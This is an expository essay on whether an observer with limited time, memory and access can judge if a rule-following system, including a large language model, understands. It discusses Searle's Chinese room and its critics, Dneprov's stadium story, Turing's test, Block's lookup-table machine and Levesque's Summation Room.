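# Can a limited observer judge whether a rule-following system understands?

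## The question and its terms

Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued about whether a system that works entirely by rules can understand anything. A narrower question is whether an observer who has limited time and memory, and can ask only a limited number of questions, can judge if such a system understands. This question has become practical with large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether such a model understands what it reads and writes.

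"The Game", a 1961 short story by Anatoly Dneprov (the pen name of Anatoly Mickevich), gives a simple case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises it, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each student takes binary numbers from a neighbour, does a small calculation and passes the result along. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

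Did anything in the stadium understand Portuguese? Someone outside, who reads only the fluent Russian sentence, would naturally assume so. A student on the benches would say no: she saw a few digits and one rule at a time, and none of it had anything to do with Portuguese. Dneprov's protagonist sides with the student. But neither of them saw much. The reader had one sentence, which a phrasebook could have supplied. The student had about one part in 1,400 of the process, and no view of the arrangement that made it a translation. (John Searle's Chinese room, the subject of the next section, puts one man in the students' place.)

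### The system and the judge

In this report, a rule-following system is one in which explicit rules or a program determine every step. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gives the example of a human computer, a person whose job is to do calculations from a book of rules and who "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". A digital computer does the same with rules stored in its memory.

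A trained neural network also counts as a rule-following system, although nobody wrote its rules. It turns input into output through a long series of multiplications, using billions of numbers set by a training procedure. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that engineers know the hardware, the algorithm and the training objective of these models, and still fail to predict many of their abilities. So a judge may learn very little about what a system will do from knowing that it follows rules. Chance also makes little difference to whether a system counts. Many chatbots choose the next word partly at random, and Turing allowed for machines with an instruction to throw a die. He added that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has such an instruction, because basing its choices on the digits of pi would produce a similar effect.

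The judge is whoever decides, from inside or outside the system, whether it understands. Five of the judge's limits matter, and all are familiar from ordinary life.

- Questions: a driving examiner watches one route on one afternoon and passes the candidate for every road in the country.
- Time: a recruiter with twenty minutes for each applicant goes home with good questions unasked.
- Memory: a juror in the third week of a trial has lost the first witness's exact words, and misses that the last witness contradicted them.
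- Computing power: a shopper suspects that the bill is wrong but cannot add forty prices in her head. She holds all the evidence and cannot use it.
- Access: the buyer of a used car may not lift the bonnet.

People easily overlook the shopper's problem. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. He called this assumption useful but false.

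A judge has outside access if they see only what goes into a system and what comes out, and inside access if they see some of the steps or parts that produce the output. Turing describes a wheel that clicks between three positions, with a lever to stop it and a lamp, the only outward sign of its state, that lights in just one position. When the lamp is dark, an outside observer cannot tell from that alone which of the other two positions the wheel is in, but anyone who opens the case can see. Inside access can be partial, as it was for the student in the stadium, who had it only for her own sums.

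The Turing test is the best-known procedure for a judge who works under such limits. Turing began with a party game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the interrogator has to tell machine from human. The exchange is typed, so the interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, and may not demand practical demonstrations. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, but he did not offer this figure as a pass mark. The test severely restricts access and time, and therefore the number of questions. It restricts memory less, because the interrogator can reread the typed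 conversation. Researchers have since run versions of the test on chatbots, and a later section covers the results.

### Three senses of "understands"

Turing proposed the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. People kept asking it, and they ask at least three different questions about understanding.

In the competence sense, a system understands a domain if it reliably gives right answers throughout it. Research on language processing has mostly used this sense. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains that the field has judged systems by whether they can perform tasks that people believe require understanding. An observer can gather the right kind of evidence from outside the system, by collecting more answers from more parts of the domain, but getting enough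 of it is difficult. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, observe that people usually see "only a thin slice of past performance", often under routine conditions.

A system understands in the structural sense if it gives right answers because its inner workings capture the regularities of the domain. Queloz and Beckmann defend a version of this view against philosophers who treat competence as sufficient for understanding. They compare a novice driver, who knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, with a mechanic, who knows that fluid circulates through the radiator to cool the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block it. The two might perform equally well on an uneventful trip, but only the mechanic can work out which repair will help.

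A judge outside can look for signs of such structure, and Queloz and Beckmann list five:

1. a short explanation that states the principle
2. accurate prediction of new data
3. success on hard cases the system has not met before
4. sensible answers to what-if questions
5. errors that follow a pattern

They call the signs fallible, and say the signs work because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show them consistently without the inner model. That qualification matters because a machine with far more storage than any person might produce the same signs without the model.

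Examining a system's internals seems more direct than observing its behavior, but the findings still need interpreting. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models develop internal structures functionally analogous to the kind of human understanding that consists in seeing connections, though the models rely on a "motley mix of mechanisms". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a match between a model's internal states and some state of affairs does not prove that the model represents it, because models sensitive to different properties of their input can develop similar internal geometry.

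In Searle's intrinsic sense, understanding is a grasp of meaning that belongs to the system itself, and not merely to the people who interpret its output. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) insisted that the line between the mental and the non-mental cannot be "just in the eye of the beholder". He thought that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing", and that people say it knows how to add because tools are extensions of human purposes.

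Searle argues that neither right answers nor the right program shows that a system understands, because both can be present without any understanding. In his view, whether it understands depends on whether it has causal powers equivalent to a brain's. He treats the question of which materials could have those powers as an empirical one, like whether photosynthesis could run on something other than chlorophyll, but nobody has yet devised a test to settle it.

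Stevan Harnad, who also found competence insufficient, argued in 1990 that symbols get their meaning only by connecting, at some point, to something outside language. *Agentic Large Language Models* retells his comparison of a system without that connection to a beginner trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. If Harnad is right, a camera and a pair of hands are relevant evidence of whether a system understands, though Searle denied that they would add anything.

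Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the views along similar lines (behaviour, internal organisation, connection to the world) and concludes that disputes about whether AI systems understand often stem more from prior assumptions about what understanding requires than from the evidence. That seems right, and it means two judges can contradict each other in words while agreeing on every fact. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), for instance, says that the models have rich internal representations but lack human-like understanding, and the two claims are consistent.

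### A pupil who has learnt the answers

Suppose a pupil has memorised all 144 entries of the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 but has never noticed that each row goes up by equal steps. Her teacher asks twenty questions from the table, she gets them all right, and the teacher concludes that she understands.

If the domain is the table, the teacher is right in the competence sense, because the pupil will answer any of the 144 questions. But the teacher is wrong in the structural sense, because the pupil couldn't work out 8 × 13 even if she were told that 8 × 12 is 96. If the domain is multiplication in general, failing that question means she lacks understanding in the competence sense too, so the judgment depends heavily on where the judge draws the boundary of the domain.

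The intrinsic sense can give a different answer from the structural one. A pocket calculator can work out 8 × 13, and many products that nobody has ever listed, by a procedure that follows the regularities of arithmetic. On the definitions above, it has a better claim than the pupil to structural understanding of multiplication. But the pupil knows what eight apples are and knows that the teacher is asking her about numbers. If Searle is right, she has some intrinsic understanding and the calculator has none.

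Turing remarked that his game, without the human competitor, is already used as the viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a line of verse, and the candidate replies that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner is asking questions whose answers the candidate is unlikely to have memorised, which works only if the examiner can guess roughly what the candidate might have memorised.

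### Two errors

Over-attribution is crediting a system with understanding it lacks, and under-attribution is denying understanding it has. Anyone alleging either error must specify which sense of understanding they mean. For example, the teacher over-attributes structural understanding to the pupil but is right about her competence on the table.

Work on "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what other people believe, offers likely cases of both recitation and real ability. Keller and Eisenmann review a 2024 study in which the language model GPT-4 matched people on standard false-belief puzzles. Critics objected that the puzzles had probably been in its training data, so the model could have been reciting answers. When other researchers wrote new puzzles, GPT-4 still did better than chance but scored about ten percentage points below people. GPT-4 apparently has some of this ability,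 but less than the first result suggested.

The opposite, subtler mistake is to treat wrong answers as proof that a system lacks an ability. In one classic puzzle, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so the right answer is that she expects chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, but the older model GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she could not see the popcorn. He doubted that these systems had a theory of mind. Later work, which Keller and Eisenmann also describe, found that many such errors occurred because the model had not inferred that a person can see through a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors went away. The wrong answers therefore did not prove that the model could not represent beliefs.

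Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, complain that the usual debate treats over-ascription of human qualities as the main danger, although under-ascription also does harm. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which concerns the moral standing of AI systems rather than their understanding, notes that people are disposed to both errors and have already made both about animals. Both errors should also count when assessing a judge, because a judge who always answers "no" is useless despite never over-ascribing anything.

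### Missing evidence, or none to be had

When a judge errs or cannot decide, it matters whether the judge lacks evidence that exists or whether no evidence could settle the question. The teacher lacked evidence that one more question would have supplied. The shopper with the long bill needs only a pencil. In principle, more time, memory or access can help with such failures.

The other possibility comes up mostly with the intrinsic sense. Turing considered the extreme view that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. He replied that by the same standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, and that people get by with the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Searle rejected the comparison. He said he was asking what we attribute to other people when we attribute mental states to them, not how we know they have those states. He took it for granted that minds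 are real and knowable, but held that behaviour and programs were the wrong place to look. Bye and Kuhlmann are less hopeful. They write that the difficulty of verifying inner experience in a computer is "not a temporary limitation awaiting better tools", though they state this more than they argue for it, and their own case does not depend on it. The claim also bears on understanding only if understanding requires inner experience, which many philosophers would dispute.

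It can be hard to tell which predicament a judge is in. Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, so that a visitor could walk inside. He wrote that the visitor would find only parts pushing on one another, and never anything to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception was not to be found in a machine. But his visitor is also rather like a student in Dneprov's stadium who can inspect every bench and still has no plan of the whole. If the verdict is structural, the moving parts are the evidence required, and the visitor may simply have too many of them to follow at once.

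## The man inside the Chinese room

Unlike Leibniz's visitor, who only looks at the machine, the man in John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, whom philosophers usually call the operator, carries out every step himself. He therefore seems ideally placed to say whether the machine understands anything.

### Searle's argument

Searle was writing about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had built to answer questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and leaves angrily without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, even though the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's machines could give the same answer by drawing on stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a machine literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand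 stories. Searle called this position strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

To test the strong view, Searle asked what it would be like if his own mind worked as the program does. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. The rules pick out symbols only by their shapes, which is all Searle means by "formal". The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. He doesn't know this, and as far as he can tell he is matching squiggles.

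The people outside the room also give the man stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. Eventually the programmers write the rules so well, and he follows them so well, that his Chinese answers pass for a native speaker's. Someone outside the room who read both sets of answers would find them equally good. The man notices a difference, because he understands the English but none of the Chinese.

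Searle concluded that Schank's computer does not understand its stories either, since it has nothing that he lacks in the Chinese case. He also concluded that the program does not explain human understanding, because the whole program runs in the room without any understanding. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees (his French was worse than his English, and his German worse than his French), but he held that he understood no Chinese at all and that the computer understood nothing of its stories.

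The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the core of the argument to three steps, in which C is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program C such that any system running C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The third step follows from the other two. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "I" in the second step, because critics doubt that the man is the system that runs the program, and some doubt that he is the right person to ask about understanding.

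### The systems reply and the memorised book

The man in the room has a rule book, a stock of symbols and scratch paper for his intermediate results. According to the systems reply, the whole arrangement understands, and the man is only one part of it. The philosopher Georges Rey compared him to a computer's central processing unit, which carries out instructions but which nobody expects to understand the program.

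Searle replied by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does the calculations in his head and works outdoors. Now "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", and he still doesn't know which symbol means hamburger. Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it has become a part of him.

Some defenders answered that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle accused them of begging the question. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He added that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, because at some level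 of description it processes information.

The man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing inside him understands it. According to the encyclopedia, Jack Copeland replied that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls. A fielder who says he can't solve such equations is telling the truth, but he is a poor authority on what his brain is doing. Searle's description of the Chinese subsystem has a similar weakness, because it actually describes what the English-speaking man knows.

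The stomach objection is better, because it forces defenders of the systems reply to say which systems count as understanding. They can at least point to the room's competence, since people outside can ask it new questions and get sensible answers. It is hard to see how anyone could read a stomach's output as answers to questions without making up the answers themselves.

### A second mind in the room

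Defenders of the virtual mind reply claim, more carefully, that a running program might create a new agent, distinct from both the man and the room, much as a games console can run a character who speaks only Chinese alongside another who speaks only English. David Cole argued for this by imagining that the people outside ask in Chinese how tall the answerer is, where it lives and what it had for breakfast. The replies will not give Searle's height, address or breakfast. His memories and opinions don't influence them, and neither does his personality, apart from his industriousness.

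Cole then imagined a program that also answers in Korean. The Korean answers might show different memories from the Chinese ones, and each answerer might deny knowing the other's language. There would then seem to be two minds, and because they have incompatible properties, they cannot both be the man or both be the room. David Chalmers defended a similar view and called the operator a "demon" who only makes the causal connections work.

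None of this proves that a second mind exists. A character in a novel also has a height and a favourite breakfast, but readers don't conclude that the character understands anything. The novelist does the understanding. The operator cannot fill that role in the room, because he doesn't know there is a character. The programmers might fill it, if they had foreseen every question and written every answer.

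The physicist Roger Penrose imagined a room the size of India, with Indians carrying out the algorithm. He thought it very implausible that a virtual mind, with some disembodied understanding, would accompany the work without affecting the workers' own consciousness. Cole had already described a case that challenges this intuition. Suppose each neuron in your brain were conscious, and aware of its own activity and its signals to its neighbours. The neurons would find it just as implausible that together they understood English. Incredulity is therefore weak evidence for either side, and the virtual mind reply shows only that the operator's ignorance is compatible with understanding in the room.

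### Whom to ask

Searle himself described an observer whose judgment changes on learning what is inside a robot. If the robot behaved just like a person, Searle wrote, it would be rational to attribute a mind to it, "pending some reason not to". The observer should stop doing so on learning that a man inside was shuffling symbols he could not interpret, some of which, unknown to him, came from the robot's sensors. For Searle, then, an observer can correct a mistaken judgment based on behavior by learning how the robot works. But this observer learns only that the robot runs a formal program, not what the program contains. The man inside knows more about the program, though not necessarily enough to judge whether the system understands.

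*Searle's Inside Man*, a Substack post by the pseudonymous blogger zinbiel, argues that the man inside is the wrong person to ask whether the room understands Chinese. Zinbiel imagines a room with two slots. The operator uses the rule book to process questions from the Chinese slot and answers questions from the English slot himself. This is barely a change, since Searle's room already takes questions in both languages. After a long exchange in Chinese about burgers, someone asks through each slot, in its own language, "Do you know what we've been discussing?" The operator replies in English that he wasn't aware of any discussion, though he suspects the symbols are Chinese. The Chinese reply is "Of course I know."

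The English reply comes entirely from the operator's own brain. He did not use the rule book to produce it, and he would have said much the same if the rules had been quite different. As evidence about the room, his reply resembles a bystander's testimony, even though he carries out all the rules himself. In zinbiel's terms he is a "false cognitive proxy", one thinking system that stands in for another. Readers who imagine themselves in the room rely on the same proxy.

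The Chinese reply isn't much better as evidence, because a program designed to imitate a Chinese speaker would produce it whether or not anything in the room understood. The two slots therefore give a reason to doubt the man's report, but they don't provide a reliable one.

The operator has complete access in one respect, since he carries out every step. But zinbiel compares the operator's view to watching a film one pixel at a time and then trying to review it. Working so closely with the details may even make the system harder to judge. A reader who identified the part of speech of every word in a novel would probably follow the plot less well than someone who just read the book.

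Suppose the operator has suffered brain damage and can remember nothing beyond the last rule. He still follows written instructions reliably and the intermediate results are written down, so the room converses exactly as before. It would be strange to give any weight to this man's opinion of what the room understands. In zinbiel's view, a normal operator has a milder form of the same disability, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers and see how they all relate.

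The normal operator and the forgetful operator seem to differ only in degree as judges of the room. Both would need to see how a huge number of steps fit together, and the normal operator is only slightly closer to doing so. But the forgetful operator is right about himself. He can know, without remembering the rules, that a Chinese character means nothing to him, and the normal operator says "I don't understand" for the same reason.

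The case of the forgetful operator damages Searle's argument only if the operator's "no" is a finding about whether the room understands. If the operator is only reporting that he himself doesn't understand, his bad memory doesn't matter, but Searle then needs another way to get from the man's ignorance to the room's. In 1980 Searle did this by having the man memorise the book, so that nothing outside him was left to do the understanding. A man who forgets each rule as he finishes it cannot memorise the book, and neither can anyone else if the program is large.

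### 4,400 years for one token

Carrying out rules takes very little memory. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for playing chess, a set of instructions in ordinary language for a person to follow by hand. The person need not know the rules of chess, or even that the game exists. He needs the current instruction, the symbols it mentions and a place to write the result. He could follow the instructions perfectly and still be unable to judge whether they make for good chess, because he would have to connect a rule on one page with a sum on another and notice that together they keep the king safe.

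A language model makes the gap easy to measure. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers set by training, that uses all of them for each token (a word or part of one). Each parameter takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the model performs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, leaving aside some smaller computations. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so an operator who did one operation a second, day and night, would spend about 4,400 years on each token. If he worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for forty years, he would complete about a five-hundredth of one token.

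For each of those operations he has to keep in mind a parameter, an incoming value and perhaps a running total, which any schoolchild could do. But he can learn almost nothing about what the model is doing from a single multiplication. He would have to relate it to billions of others, most of which happened before he was born. The parameters alone would fill 140 million pages, at five hundred to a page.

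Searle insisted that a slow thinker would still be a thinker, and zinbiel agrees that speed is unlikely to decide the question. But the operator forgets far faster than the room works. Speeding up both together would not help, because he would forget faster too.

The operator may be a much better judge of a small program. As zinbiel concedes, a person stepping through a crude program might notice that it treats "The cat sat on the mat" just as it would treat "The bork sat on the zork". His verdict that the program captures nothing about cats would then be useful, at least on structural understanding. But he would have reached it by studying the rules, not by noticing that he couldn't read the symbols.

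Some of Searle's critics think that whether the room understands depends on what is in the rule book. The LessWrong post *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment* combines the systems reply with an argument it credits to David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. On this view, a room that uses a lookup table, a list of ready-made answers, does not understand, but a room that works from an internal model of how things in the world are related would. An attentive operator might be able to tell the two rooms apart, because looking up an entry is a different task from calculating with a model. Searle's operator would still report knowing no Chinese in either room.

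### Would a perfect memory help?

Searle has a good answer to all this, which is that the operator's memory was never the point. If formal rules cannot supply meaning, an operator who remembered every step would simply remember more squiggles. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the reasoning as three axioms, using "syntax" for the form of symbols and "semantics" for their meaning:

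1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.

Searle concluded that a program neither constitutes a mind nor is sufficient for one. He thought this applied equally to neural networks, in which many simple units work at once. He imagined a gym full of English speakers, each doing the job of one or more units. None of them knows Chinese, and one man working step by step could compute anything they compute together. Searle argued that if the computation doesn't make the one man understand Chinese, it doesn't make them understand it either.

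The operator might come to understand Chinese if he had a perfect memory, endless time and the ability to survey the whole rule book at once. Searle said in 1990 that there was "no way" for the operator to learn Chinese in the system as described, because he could never find out what any symbol means. That seems right for an ordinary man, but an unlimited operator could work like a codebreaker, trying any string of symbols on the rule book and studying what came back. He might find a small group of symbols that behave exactly as numbers do in sums. Those could lead him to dates, then to ages, and perhaps to the words for parents and children.

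It is hard to say whether the patterns would fix a single interpretation, but "no way" looks too strong. Even zinbiel, who finds it deeply implausible that the operator would learn Chinese, does not rule it out for someone with superhuman memory and powers of inference. The philosopher Tim Crane thought the man would need much less. In his view, if the man memorised the rules and then started acting in the world of Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols mean.

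Searle can accept most of this. The codebreaker succeeds because he attaches the Chinese symbols to things he already understands, such as numbers and parents. Running the program did not give him those meanings. Step 2 of the argument is only that a man could run the program without *thereby* understanding Chinese, and that remains true.

The defence works, but it requires a very odd operator. The man needs a superhuman memory to hold an entire fluent program in his head, because otherwise something outside him might understand. Yet his insight must be ordinary enough that he sees nothing in the program. Such a person may be possible, but readers are confident that he would understand nothing because they imagine themselves baffled by a page of Chinese. That is a poor guide to the mind of someone who has memorised 70 billion numbers.

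Searle could also rely on axiom 3 alone, without the operator. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, objected that this begs the question. Supporters of strong AI believe that the right processing of symbols, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, can produce meaning, and axiom 3 is just the denial of that belief. They estimated that the axiom already assumes 90 per cent of the conclusion.

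Searle described his premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics as true by definition "at one level". The shape of a mark is not its meaning, but a running computer is a physical object in which symbols cause other things to happen, and we can't determine what such an object can do from a definition of "syntax". Margaret Boden argued that these effects already give a program "a toehold in semantics".

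The axiom therefore needs independent support. In his 1980 paper, Searle wrote that no formal principles could be sufficient for understanding because a human could follow them "without understanding anything", which again relies on the operator. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he says that the conclusion follows immediately from the formal character of programs and the content of minds, but then adds that he showed it with the Chinese room. This reasoning is circular because his confidence that the operator doesn't understand, however good the man's memory, depends on the axiom, and his case for the axiom depends largely on the operator.

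Searle had one argument that does not depend on the man in the room. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The comparison is good if understanding is like rain, but less convincing if it is like chess, since a person following Turing's paper machine produces moves that an opponent has to answer. Searle would say that nobody in that room understands the game, and his critics would say that he has again considered only the man, not the whole system.

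Even if Searle can rely only on the operator's ignorance, his argument still shows that someone can carry out a program perfectly, and produce excellent answers, without grasping what the answers mean. Running the right program therefore need not give understanding to whoever runs it. The argument doesn't show that there is no understanding in the room. Searle grants the room competence by supposing that its answers are perfect. The operator can't judge the room's structure, and his report about intrinsic understanding covers only himself.

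### The mill, the stadium and the dark room

In another version of Searle's room, the man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. As the encyclopedia notes, he can't have learnt this about the pipes from the man's ignorance. He was relying on the old intuition behind Leibniz's mill, that machinery of this kind isn't the sort of thing that has a mind. Leibniz's visitor, who was looking for perception rather than an understanding of Chinese, sees the parts of the mill one after another and misses the whole. The man at the valves has the advantage of touching every part, but he also encounters them one at a time.

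In *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), 1,400 people imitate a Soviet computer called Ural, dividing the labour so that each of them sees almost none of the steps. The Georgian delegation serves as its memory, the Ukrainians hold the rules of grammar and the Russians hold the dictionary. The narrator cuts each number down to its first four digits and passes it on. By the third hour he has dealt with at least seventy numbers and is bored.

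In the story, a student from Saratov gets fed up and leaves the game early, and the narrator hands his numbers to the man who had been sitting on her left. Nobody suspects an error. The next day Professor Zarubin, who organised the game, reads out the translation, and the last word is "ekkedt" where it should have been "effort". Anyone who could read the output would have spotted the mistake at once, but the people doing the calculation could not tell a sound translation from a damaged one. Their unanimous "No!" when Zarubin asks whether machines can think should therefore not count for much.

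Only one participant, Anton Golovin, objects. He says that the participants acted like neurons, and that nobody ever claimed a single neuron has thoughts of its own. Zarubin replies that the air in the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of them could conceive, and Golovin sits down. Golovin gave up too easily, because Zarubin had made the idea sound ridiculous, as Penrose later did with the virtual mind, but had not shown that it was false.

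In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In Churchland and Churchland's luminous room, a critic of this theory pumps a magnet up and down in the dark. This produces electromagnetic waves, but he sees no light, so he concludes that such waves could never amount to light. In fact his hand is too slow by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and the waves are too long and too weak for human eyes. Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand. They object only that he can't prove this from the fact that the room seems to lack understanding.

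Searle rejected comparisons of this sort because, he said, electromagnetic radiation is a physical phenomenon with causal powers that people can discover, whereas symbols have no physical properties of their own. This is true of an abstract program, but not of one that a man or a chip is running. The analogy has a different weakness. Maxwell's supporters could in principle make the magnet oscillate faster until the critic saw light. Speeding up the Chinese room would only make its answers arrive sooner, and Searle has already granted that the answers are perfect.

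## A questioner facing a giant lookup table

The man in the Chinese room sees every step but never the whole, while a questioner outside reads complete answers without seeing the steps behind them. She can ask whatever she likes, but Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that understands nothing and would not be exposed by any of her questions, however searching.

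### Aunt Bertha on tape

Block starts from a typed conversation that lasts an hour at most. Typing speed is limited and a keyboard has a fixed set of keys, so only a finite number of conversations fit into the hour. Block imagines a very large team of programmers listing every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible throughout. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would if she were questioned by teletype.

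The machine that uses the list is very simple. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When she types again, it picks from the conversations that match everything so far. A tidier version is a tree in which every remark the questioner could make leads to one stored reply, and every reply leads to all the remarks she could make next.

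Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than other people, so his conclusion also applies fairly well to understanding.

He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The machine has that capacity. Its table covers brilliant questions as well as dull ones, so a more skilful questioner would do no better, and neither would many questioners working for many years, provided each conversation stopped within the hour. The machine is fully competent at hour-long conversation, but nothing in how it works captures the regularities of any subject it discusses.

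McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the trick works only if someone fixes the time limit in advance and the judges don't compare notes. If two judges typed the same remarks to the tree version, they would get identical replies. That would be suspicious, though it wouldn't prove that the machine used a table, because any program that starts each conversation in the same state and makes no random choices will also repeat itself.

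Block uses a chess example to show why the inner workings matter even if the replies are perfect. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with the white pieces against one and the black against the other, and passes each grandmaster's moves to his opponent. He looks like a genius until people learn his method. They can change their minds about him without changing what they mean by "intelligent", because everyone already accepts that a performance can mislead about its source. Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disagrees about the machine and argues that the verdict should depend on the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its inner processes. If he is right, the questioner may be able to judge the machine from outside, but would still have to find something wrong with an hour of replies that Block stipulates are sensible.

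### The size of the table

Suppose the questioner may send a single message of 100 characters, chosen from a set of 20,000, which is a generous allowance for written Chinese. A table with one reply for every possible message needs

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴³⁰ entries.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10³⁵⁰ replies. Nearly all of these messages are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, 10²³⁰ would remain, which is still too many to store. This table covers only an opening message. If the reply to a second message of the same length has to take account of the first, the exponent in the number of replies doubles.

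Block estimated that his machine would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He took George Miller's estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed ("utterly arbitrarily") that 10¹⁵ of them were meaningful, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. McDermott let the judge type up to 500 characters a turn, mostly in common words, and counted about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn. For an interview of fifty exchanges, he gave a tree of about 10¹⁷,⁵⁰⁰ nodes. His figures multiply out to nearer 10¹⁸,³⁵⁰, though a tree of either size would be too large to build.

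### The Summation Room

Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rule book and still knows no Chinese. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Hector Levesque (2009) objects that whether the man learns Chinese depends on what is in the book. Searle needs a book that a man could memorise without learning the language, and Levesque claims that no such book exists. But nobody knows what a complete rule book for Chinese would look like, so Levesque makes his case with a simpler skill.

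In Levesque's Summation Room, a man who cannot add is given a list of twenty ten-digit numbers by people outside and has to return their sum. Levesque considers four books that the man might use.

Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The man uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until he reaches a single entry, which is the right sum, and copies it out. Levesque thinks it uncontroversial that this man is not adding, and that he still wouldn't be adding if he had memorised the book.

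But Book A would have 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe (about 10¹⁰⁰ according to Levesque, though the usual estimate is 10⁸⁰). Levesque agrees with Searle that a man who had the book could produce sums without knowing how to add, but he says that nobody can have it and compares it to a perpetual motion machine.

Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a table of the hundred sums of two single digits, and four procedures that build on one another:

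1. Look up the sum of two digits in the table.
2. Add one digit to a three-digit number by using the table three times.
3. Add up a column of twenty digits, plus anything carried from the previous column, by repeating the second procedure twenty times.
4. Work through the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest.

Suppose the digits in the right-hand column come to 94. The man writes 4 and carries 9 into the next column. No column can total more than 199, even with the largest possible carry, so three digits are always enough to hold the total. The job takes 600 look-ups in a table of a hundred entries, and the method gives the right answer for all 10²⁰⁰ lists.

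Levesque claims that a man who learns Book B has literally learnt to add. The man takes numbers apart, works out small sums and puts the results together, much as children do at school. He may not realise that he is adding, or even that the marks are numbers. Levesque compares him to Bob, who speaks French but doesn't know that it is Alice's first language. Searle could accept that the man has this modest kind of knowledge and still deny that he grasps what the marks mean.

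Levesque uses Books C and D to show that a procedure can rely on a big table and still count as addition. Book D works like Book B but takes two columns at a time, with a table of 100 × 100 entries. In Book C, the man has a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10²⁰ pairs in all, which Levesque put at the limit of what engineers could build in 2009. The man uses it to add each number on the list to a running total, keeping track of the carries. Book D adds in base 100 and Book C in base 10¹⁰, instead of the usual base 10.

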